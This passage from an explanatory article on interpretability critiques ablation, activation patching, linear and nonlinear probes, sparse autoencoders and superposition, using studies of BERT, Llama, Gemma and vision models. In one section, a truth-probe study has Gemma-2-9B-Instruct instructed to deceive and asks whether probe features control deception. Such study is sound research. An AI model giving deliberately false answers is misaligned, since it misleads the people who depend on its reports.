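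For Spanish gender in layer 2, they changed the 50 neurons with the largest differences between class averages:

| Change to the 50 neurons | CLWV errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted towards the other gender | 37% | 49% |
| Set to zero | 0% | 1% |

About three quarters of the errors after shifting were of the intended kind. The other errors, which account for the remaining 12 percentage points, show that the shift also changed other information.

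Ablation was generally ineffective. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. After they zeroed 600 to 700 neurons, the model made many errors, but it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. Sometimes, ablating the lowest-ranked neurons first gave better results than ablating the highest-ranked ones first.

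Shifting a neuron's activation can change it much more than zeroing it does. Suppose a neuron averages 0.1 for masculine words and −0.1 for feminine ones. Zeroing it changes a typical masculine activation by 0.1, while shifting it with a coefficient of 8 changes it by 1.6, or 16 times as much. The task was also easy, because the model only had to reproduce a word that the researchers had left visible in its input. It may be able to do that with many neurons zeroed.

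With shifting, the rankings also had a different order from best to worst. The table shows the CLWV in layer 2 at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

| Property | Ranked by probe weights | Greedy Gaussian search | Ranked by class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
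| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The greedy search had found the best small groups of neurons for probing, but those neurons were the least effective here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

However, the comparison favours the ranking by class averages. That ranking puts the neurons with the largest $|q_j(z') - q_j(z)|$ first, and the formula shifts those neurons furthest. Some of the ranking's advantage may therefore come from a larger change to the activations. A fairer test would shift each group of neurons by the same total amount.

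### Why a null result does not prove disuse

If an ablation has no effect, the model may still use the neurons. In a variant of the first example, the model adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ and writes "are" if the sum is positive. After a plural subject, the sum is 2. Setting either neuron to zero lowers the sum to 1, so the model still writes "are". Ablating only one neuron never changes the answer, even though the model uses both in every sentence. Ablating both removes the preference.

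Measuring probabilities could detect the change that a test counting only changed answers would miss. If the sum is the difference between the scores of "are" and "is", softmax over the two words gives "are" a probability of 88% when both neurons work and 73% when only one does.

The effect of switching off a neuron also depends on the test sentences. On a set of natural sentences, switching off Lakretz and colleagues' plural neuron reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but switching off the singular neuron had no comparable effect. The singular neuron's effect was visible in controlled sentences, most clearly in those with a plural noun after a singular subject.

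Zeroing a neuron also changes little if its usual activation is close to zero. If the researchers intervene in a late layer, the model may already have moved the information elsewhere.

### Why a large effect may be unspecific

Conversely, neurons aren't necessarily dedicated to a property just because disabling them disrupts it. Suppose a neuron averages 10.1 after plural subjects and 9.9 after singular ones, and the next layer relies on it always being about 10. A probe could predict grammatical number from this difference if the noise were small enough. Setting the neuron to zero would remove the difference, but also shift the activation by about 10, which could disrupt everything the next layer does. Fixing the neuron at 10 would remove the information about grammatical number with much smaller side effects.

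A recent experiment on a larger model had a big effect that is hard to interpret for this reason. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons that help Llama-3-8B choose the grammatical category of the next word. They studied 458,752 feed-forward neurons and estimated each one's contribution with integrated gradients:

$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{a_j}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P}{\partial x_j}\left(\frac{k}{m}\,a_j\right)$$

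Here $a_j$ is the neuron's actual activation and $P$ is the probability of the category. The derivative measures how much $P$ changes when the activation changes slightly. The formula averages this derivative over $m = 10$ steps between zero and $a_j$, then multiplies the average by $a_j$. The result approximates how much $P$ would fall if the activation were zero.

In each layer, the researchers took the neurons that were most often among the top contributors for nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They used a statistical test to keep those that appeared more often than expected for some categories. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. The table shows how often disabling them changed the category of the next word the model predicted.

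| Original category | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The control used the same number of random neurons in each layer, so the number of neurons alone does not explain the large effect. But the selected neurons were also unusually influential, and most of the random ones probably were not. Disabling any set of highly influential neurons might change the next word, and often its category too.

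A stricter control would disable influential neurons that failed the statistical test. In the last layer, for instance, Saki Norouzi and colleagues kept 97 of 202 candidates, leaving 105 that contributed strongly but showed no clear preference for a category. To show how specific the effect is, they could also disable only the neurons selected for verbs and check whether performance fell more on verbs than on nouns.

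The experiment also does not show that a probe had found neurons the model uses. The researchers trained a classifier that predicted the next word's category with 91% accuracy. Its inputs were whether each of the last layer's 97 neurons was among the top contributors to the model's prediction, rather than the neurons' activations. Those inputs depend on the model's output, so the accuracy does not measure what a probe could decode from the activations.

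### Copying activations between inputs

Activation patching avoids some problems with zeroing by using activations that the model itself produced. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output moves towards the first's.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used patching and linear probes to study rhyme. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second. They trained probes on the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, to predict that line's last word.

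In the largest tested model from each of three families, these probes did much better than probes on activations at later positions. On ordinary text, probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline using only word frequencies. The rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, so the probes' success depended on the rhyme.

The researchers then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme:

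| Model | Can a probe predict the rhyming word at the line break? | Does patching the line break change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of outputs |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

In Qwen and Llama, patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. Those models evidently kept using the information at the rhyme word, not the copy at the line break. In Gemma, patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. Probes succeeded at the line break in all three models, so they could not have revealed this difference.

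The figure for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 outputs each, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. Gemma still differs from the other two models by much more than this uncertainty.

Patching in Gemma also produced a misleading null result. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. When Ma and Rui patched them one at a time at the line break, no single head had a measurable effect. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word together did almost nothing, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of outputs.

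Information can also affect a model's output where a probe has difficulty finding it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) showed this with a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The model has a separate representation for each small square of the image, and an extra "CLS" representation from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the total number of shapes and used patching to see which activations affected the model's count.

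| Representation | Layers | Probe accuracy | Does patching change the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares containing a shape | Middle | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Squares containing a shape | Final | Above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Rises above 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | High | Yes |

In one test, the first image had two shapes and the second had only one of them. The researchers copied the shared shape's middle-layer activations from the first run into the second, and the predicted count rose from one to two. Because the second image already contained that shape, the copied activations must have carried something about the rest of the first image, although the probe could not accurately predict the total from them.

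Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that the model is still moving information from the squares to CLS in the middle layers. Changing CLS there has little effect because later layers continue to update it. By the final layers the transfer is over, so the squares no longer matter even though they contain the count.

Patching with more shapes suggests that the middle layers had incomplete information about the count. When the researchers removed two of three shapes and patched the activations for the remaining one, the predicted count rose from one to two, never to three. The low probe accuracy in these layers does not prove that the exact count was missing, because a nonlinear probe might have found it and the probes were trained on only about 750 images.

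### Do the parts with the largest probe weights matter most?

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether, when a probe's direction affects the output, the parts of the model with the largest weights in that direction cause the effect. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and a probe for whether a statement is true. Truth is not a linguistic property in the sense used here, but the same question arises for part of speech or grammatical number.

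They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates a layer's activations $h$ as a weighted sum of 16,384 fixed directions $d_i$, called features. As in a transcoder, only a few are active at a time. The probe's score is then approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is. The researchers ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. The other used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to small changes in the feature. The two top 100s had only 12 features in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

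Next, the researchers removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed. They also measured how much the probe's score changed relative to its original size.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
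| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Intervening on the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as intervening on the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many of the model's answers. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the interventions did not make its output meaningless.

The results in *Decodability is Not Causality* are more favourable to the probe as a guide to what the model uses than the title may suggest. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, and the most effective set of 16 features was the one that contributed most to the probe's score. The researchers chose that set from the probe weights and the features' activity, without using the model's answers.

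Alignment alone was a poor guide, because a feature can have a large value of $|w \cdot d_i|$ and still contribute nothing if it is almost never active. Ranking neurons by weight without first rescaling their activations risks the same mistake.

The gap between shared and aligned features was smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equally large set of features that were high only in the probe's ranking. These results come from one layer of one model.

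The changed answers also did not become more truthful. The model had instructions to deceive. In one test, 90 of its 800 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features therefore influence whether the model answers "True" or "False", but this does not show that they control deception in general.

### When activations represent a property

Researchers often say that activations represent a property, which suggests more than that a probe can decode it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science to make the term precise. She proposes three conditions:

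1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly for some input.

A probe that generalises is good evidence that the activations carry information about the property. It cannot show that the model uses this information, because the probe's result would be the same if later layers ignored the activations. Interventions can provide evidence of use, especially if they change the property in the output and leave other things intact, which CLWV measures.

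The third condition distinguishes representing something from merely correlating with it. Suppose a model reads "the boy near the cars", and its number neurons take the values they normally have after a plural subject. If those neurons represent the subject's number, they misrepresent it here, and that would explain why the model writes "greet" instead of "greets".

A probe can suggest where such errors occur, but a wrong prediction may be the probe's own mistake. The evidence would be more convincing if the model also chose the wrong verb, and if changing the neurons to their usual values for a singular subject corrected it. Lakretz and colleagues' intact network chose the wrong verb in 12.8% of sentences of this kind, and those errors would be good cases to test.

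Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition, misrepresentation, is necessary. Harding includes it because representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts an information condition nearly identical to Harding's, along with conditions closely related to use, but rejects the misrepresentation requirement, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

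The paper also objects that Harding's conditions depend on the task. It considers this acceptable for particular applications but undesirable in a general theory. For experiments on neurons, this dependence is useful. Lakretz and colleagues' number neurons were essential when a noun of the other number separated the subject from its verb, but the network could do without either one when the subject and verb were close together. A claim that a model uses certain neurons for grammatical number therefore needs to specify the sentences and output tested.

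## Does a linear probe identify neurons or only a direction?

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations. Its weights define a direction, and the probe succeeds if words with different labels lie at different points along it. The direction may align with a single neuron or combine hundreds, and accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases.

### Accuracy is the same in any coordinates

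Suppose a researcher replaces every list of activations $h$ with $h' = Ah$, where $A$ is a matrix that has an inverse. Each new coordinate is a mixture of the old neurons, and the change loses no information. For a probe with weights $w$ on the old activations, choose the new weights $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$. Then

$$w' \cdot h' = w^\top A^{-1} A\,h = w \cdot h$$

Every word gets the same score as before, so the accuracy is the same. This also holds in the other direction, so the best accuracy a linear probe without penalties can reach is identical in both sets of coordinates.

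For example, let a layer have two neurons. One is $y$, which is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the other is $n$, independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives two new neurons:

$$u = \frac{y - n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{y + n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u$ and $v$ are each mostly noise, but $u + v = \sqrt{2}\,y$, so a probe on both is always right. The neurons $a = y + n$ and $b = n$ from the earlier example are also linear mixtures of $y$ and $n$.

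| Neurons in the layer | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ and $n$ | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| $u$ and $v$ | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| $a$ and $b$ | 63% | 50% | 100% |

Perfect accuracy requires only one neuron in the first layer but two in each of the others. A probe on both neurons scores 100% in all three layers, so its accuracy cannot distinguish them.

A linear probe for a property with two values needs only one coordinate if the first axis points along the probe's weights. With $K$ labels, $K - 1$ coordinates are enough, because only the differences between scores matter. A linear probe for 45 part-of-speech tags therefore never needs more than 44 coordinates if researchers can choose them freely. Durrani and colleagues selected hundreds of neurons in BERT, and that number depends partly on how the useful directions happen to line up with the neurons.

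### Penalties and rotation

An L2 penalty does not change this for rotations. It is the squared length of the list of weights, and a rotation leaves lengths as they were. An L1 penalty does depend on the coordinates. To output $y$ in the example, the probe needs these weights:

| Neurons | Weights | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ and $n$ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |

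The two probes make the same predictions, but the L1 penalty is 41% higher after the rotation. The penalty for a direction spread evenly over all 768 neurons of a BERT layer would be about 28 times the penalty for a direction of the same length along one neuron. Training with an L1 penalty therefore pushes the probe towards directions that lie close to a few neurons. The number of neurons it identifies depends on the penalty as well as on the activations.

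The penalties also affect how many labelled examples a probe needs. Ng, in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) explains that for methods unaffected by rotation, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty, it grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs in the worst case. Going from 100 to 10,000 irrelevant neurons multiplies their number by 100 but only doubles its logarithm.

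The L1 probe has this advantage when a few neurons are relevant and the rest are not. After a random rotation, nearly every coordinate would be slightly relevant. One can therefore check a claim about a small group of neurons by rotating the activations at random and running the same sparse probe again. If ten neurons predict much better than ten rotated coordinates, the neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison in BERT's final layer using human annotators, who found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons.

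### Where neurons are a natural unit

The model's calculations can make some coordinates special, because a feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it changes the activations (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the activations would therefore change what the layer computes.

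Gurnee and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. They probed feed-forward activations just after the nonlinear function because neurons there are more likely to be individually meaningful. The same reasoning applies to LSTMs, whose gates act on each memory cell separately, and it supports treating the number neurons that Lakretz and colleagues found as individual units.

The residual stream, the running sum between transformer layers, is different. Each layer takes its input from this sum through one matrix of weights and adds its output through another. Rotating the sum everywhere and adjusting all these matrices to compensate would leave the model's output unchanged, apart from complications in the step that normalises activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect features of the text to line up with single positions in the sum, except through quirks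 of training. This objection applies to many of the studies described earlier, including those of BERT by Durrani and colleagues and by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, because they counted neurons in the outputs of whole transformer layers.

Quirks of training can produce very large activations at a few positions in the running sum of some models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that the largest reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The positions are therefore not interchangeable in practice, but a large activation may have nothing to do with a linguistic property.

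### Superposition

Even in a privileged basis, a neuron may not correspond to a single feature of the text. A model can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

In a constructed example, two neurons store three features. When a feature is present, it adds a fixed pair of numbers to the neurons' activations: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. These directions are 120 degrees apart. The linear probe for each feature uses that feature's direction as its weights.

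| Features present | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.25, all three probes are right unless all three features occur together, because the activations are then the same as when none is present. This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together, so it suits rare features better than common ones.

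The first neuron changes with A, B and C, so it has no single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The probes for B and C each use both neurons, so the pair encodes both B and C, and only the directions distinguish them.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of superposition in the early layers of the Pythia models. Individual neurons there responded to many unrelated word sequences, and it took several neurons together to pick out a phrase such as "social security". The models' weights suggested that superposition is much more common in the first quarter of the feed-forward layers than in the rest. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one feature, such as whether a text is Python code. The researchers caution that no available method can prove that a neuron responds to only one feature.

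### Sparse autoencoder features as an alternative

If features have overlapping directions, researchers can try to find those directions and use them instead of neurons. This is the purpose of sparse autoencoders, the separately trained networks that Tiwari and colleagues used to divide up a probe's score. If the autoencoder's features match the concepts a model uses, a probe on a few of those features should learn quickly and generalise well.

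Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were varied, and many were not linguistic. One was to tell whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. The researchers built their probes as follows:

1. Record the activations at the last token of each text, in layer 20.
2. Convert them into sparse autoencoder features, using autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features.
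3. Keep the 16 or 128 features whose averages differ most between the two classes.
4. Train logistic regression with an L1 penalty on these features.

The competing methods, which used the ordinary activations, were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this both with and without the sparse autoencoder probes among the options.

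With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, a sparse autoencoder probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test performance was slightly lower when these probes were among the options. Adding options can lower test performance because a probe may score best on the validation data by luck.

The researchers expected the features to help more in difficult conditions, so they tried training sets of as few as two examples, classes as rare as 5%, and wrong labels for up to half the examples. On average, the sparse autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, these probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

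One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with training sentences in English and test sentences in another language. The eight features that differed most between the classes included one for mentions of living rooms and one that a language model described as responding to objects and materials from scientific experiments. A probe on the most relevant feature alone had an AUC 0.024 higher than a probe on all eight, so sparse features did not prevent the probe from using correlates.

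The study compares a few autoencoder features with all the neurons together, so it does not show whether features are better units than single neurons. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's word-pair check, transcoder features, which are similar to autoencoder features, did better than neurons. But Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons separated geographic facts better than sparse autoencoder features did. An autoencoder calculates its features from the activations, so it can only make their information easier to use. For these 113 tasks, an ordinary linear probe could already use that information about as well.

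### What linear success says about form

A successful linear probe does not prove that the model gives the property a direction of its own, though it is often taken as evidence of this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* includes a counterexample from GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, where the representations of the days of the week lie on a circle.

If day $j$ is at the angle $2\pi j/7$ on a circle of radius 1, a linear probe can use the position of day $i$ as the weights for that day's label. The score is then

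$$s_i = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (i-j)}{7}\right)$$

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a unit circle, and a linear probe scores each day by taking the dot product of the model's representation with that day's point. The score is 1 for the correct day and at most 0.62 for any other, so the day with the highest score is always the right one. Yet the seven days share two dimensions and form a circle, rather than having seven separate directions.

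Theoretical results give reason to expect linear representations in a model's last layer, because the model calculates its next-word scores from that layer with a linear formula. The survey points out that researchers often cite these results to support claims about earlier layers, which the results do not cover.

Moving activations along a direction does not settle the question if the probe is also used to measure the outcome. *Model Internal Sleuthing* added differences between class averages to the activations, for example to turn a past-tense form into an "-ing" form. In most models, this changed a linear probe's prediction in 98% to 100% of cases. But adding a multiple $\lambda v$ of such a difference $v$ always changes the score of a probe with weights $w$ by $\lambda\, w \cdot v$, whatever the model does with the activations. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the model's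 own output.

### Random networks that pass a linear probe

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue more generally that a linear probe can succeed for two different reasons. The property may account for most of the variation in the activations. Or the representation, even in an untrained network, may contain such a rich mixture of functions of the input that almost any smooth property is a weighted sum of them.

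Their proof considers a large number of random functions of the input, such as cosines of random weighted sums. Its main steps are:

1. If a property $z(x)$ is smooth enough, it equals an average over all possible random functions $\psi_\omega$, each multiplied by a suitable weight $\beta(\omega)$.
2. A random network with $d$ features contains a random sample of these functions.
3. A linear probe that gives feature $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$ calculates the average over the sample, which approximates the average over all functions.
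4. As with any sample average, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$:

$$\text{expected squared error} \leq \frac{K^2R^2}{d}$$

Here $K$ is the largest absolute value a random function can take, and $R^2$ is an upper bound on the average of $\beta(\omega)^2$, which is larger for more complicated properties. If $K = 1$ and $R^2 = 10$, then 1,000 random features are enough to keep the expected squared error at or below 0.01.

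The proof shows that good weights exist, but not that training a probe on a limited number of labelled examples will find them, or that a real model is wide enough for a particular property.

Kutluozen and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation with two hidden quantities, each between −1 and 1. They passed these through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small ReLU network, which was either random or trained to output the two quantities through a linear readout. They then used a linear probe to predict the quantities from the network's features and measured its performance by $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

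By a width of about 100 features, the probe did as well on random networks as on trained ones, with an $R^2$ close to 1. The researchers then reversed the prediction and tried to predict all the features from the two quantities:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - Wz - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathbb{E}h\|^2}$$

Here $z$ is the list of quantities, $h$ is the list of features, and $W$ and $\mu$ are the weights and constants that give the best prediction. The table shows results for networks with 1,024 features. Weight decay is an L2 penalty on the network's own weights during training.

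| Network | Predicting the quantities from the features | Predicting the features from the quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

The linear probe gives the same result for all three networks, although the two quantities explain nearly all the variation in one and only about a fifth in another.

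### Three tests of how much a property dominates

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to add to a linear probe:

- **Reverse predictivity** is $R^2_{\text{rev}}$, the share of variance in the activations that the properties explain.
- **Spectral concentration** measures whether the properties explain the largest principal components. For $r$ independent properties, it is the average share of variance they explain in each of the top $r$ components.
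- **Out-of-distribution generalisation** is the accuracy of a probe trained under one set of conditions and tested under another.

The two-neuron layer from the start of this section shows what the first two add. With $n$ at a standard deviation of 3, the variance of $y$ is 1 and the total variance is 10, so reverse predictivity is 0.1. The largest principal component is $n$, which is unrelated to the label. If the standard deviation of $n$ is only 0.1, the label dominates:

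| Standard deviation of $n$ | Probe accuracy | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.99 | 1 |

Rotating the two neurons changes none of these figures. The tests measure how much of the representation a property takes up, but they don't identify which neurons are involved.

All the experiments with real models use images. In the main one, Kutluozen and colleagues generated pictures of four people and two animals in two visual styles, and predicted the positions of the figures from the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer. They compared DINOv3 with a copy with random weights. The first two rows below use a single summary representation of the image, and the last two use an average over its parts.

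| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Random copy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, $R^2$ | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Tuning the L2 penalty raised the $R^2$ of the random copy's probe to 0.66, still well below that of the trained model's probe, so linear decoding did depend on training at this width of 768. The trained model's reverse predictivity was about nine times the random copy's but far below the simulation's value of nearly 1. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the trained model lies between the two extremes.

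The tests also have weaknesses. In the simulation, random networks with 1,024 features scored 0.71 on spectral concentration and 0.89 on generalisation, so at large widths only reverse predictivity clearly separated random networks from trained ones. On two other image benchmarks, linear probes performed better on trained models than on their random copies, but the trained models had lower reverse predictivity. A low score shows that the chosen properties do not dominate the representation, but a high score does not prove that they do.

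### What carries over to language

The proof and formulas do not depend on images, so a linear probe's success on a wide language model is equally compatible with both explanations. The success of untrained language networks in earlier probing studies is consistent with this. Kutluozen and colleagues expect their tests to work unchanged on language models but leave the experiments to future work.

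Two differences would make the results harder to interpret. First, the researchers generated the pictures from a known list of positions, but nobody has a complete list of the properties that determine a sentence's activations. Second, reverse predictivity for a single property, such as grammatical number, cannot exceed the share of variance in the largest principal component, so a low value would be unsurprising in a model that must also represent many other properties.

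In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components account for up to 90% of the variance in activations, while a linear probe predicts a word's inflection (its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense) with 96% accuracy. If the huge activations in these layers do not vary with inflection, reverse predictivity for inflection would be very low there, even if the model represents inflection clearly. Researchers would need to rescale the activations or remove the outliers before measuring reverse predictivity.

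### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can fail even if the model adds each property to the activations linearly. Suppose a neuron starts at 0, rises by 1 if the subject is plural and rises by 2 if the verb is in the past tense:

| Subject | Present tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | 0 | 2 |
| Plural | 1 | 3 |

A cut-off of 1.5 identifies the tense perfectly. No single cut-off does this for the subject's number, and the best is right 75% of the time if the four cases are equally common. A nonlinear probe that predicts "plural" at 1 and 3 would always be right. All the information about the subject's number is present, but because of superposition a linear probe cannot fully recover it.

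*Model Internal Sleuthing* compared linear probes with small neural networks that had 64 hidden units. The probes predicted a word's inflection and its identity, meaning its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". These are some of the results for English:

| Model and layer | Identity, linear | Identity, nonlinear | Inflection, linear | Inflection, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, middle | 61.0% | 90.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
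| BERT-Base, middle | 66.5% | 80.8% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, middle | 79.6% | 85.7% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B, middle | 86.5% | 82.3% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-2-Small, last | 53.0% | 7.5% | 90.9% | 83.7% |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe's accuracy on word identity fell from 79.9% a quarter of the way through the model to 61.0% in the middle, while the nonlinear probe's accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 90.1%. So most of the information was still there, in a less linear form, but someone who used only the linear probe might conclude that the model had lost much of it. For inflection, the two probes did almost equally well.

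The nonlinear probe's advantage could come from memorising. When predicting word identity from the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was about 29 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but about 31 points more accurate on random labels for each word form. Its selectivity, the difference between accuracy on real and random labels, was therefore lower, at 9.6 points compared with 11.7 for the linear probe. *Model Internal Sleuthing* concludes that some of the extra accuracy reflects memorisation rather than linguistic structure.

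This matters more for whether the model groups "walk" with "walked" than for whether the activations still identify the word. A probe can only give each word form its own random label if it can tell the forms apart, so high accuracy on the control task is further evidence that the activations identify the word.

A nonlinear probe can also miss information that is present. In the last layer of GPT-2-Small, it identified only 7.5% of words, while the linear probe identified 53.0%. The linear probe was better at identifying words in the last layer of most of the English models. A nonlinear probe with only 64 hidden units cannot imitate every linear probe when there are thousands of possible words, and its training may also have gone badly. Researchers who want to argue that information is absent should therefore try several kinds of probe.

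Researchers should also try different labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes that predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time. When the pieces were instead labelled by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth of the model's seven layers. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Its colour depends on whether these two facts match, just as grammatical number did in the earlier example, where two neurons matched only for plural nouns.
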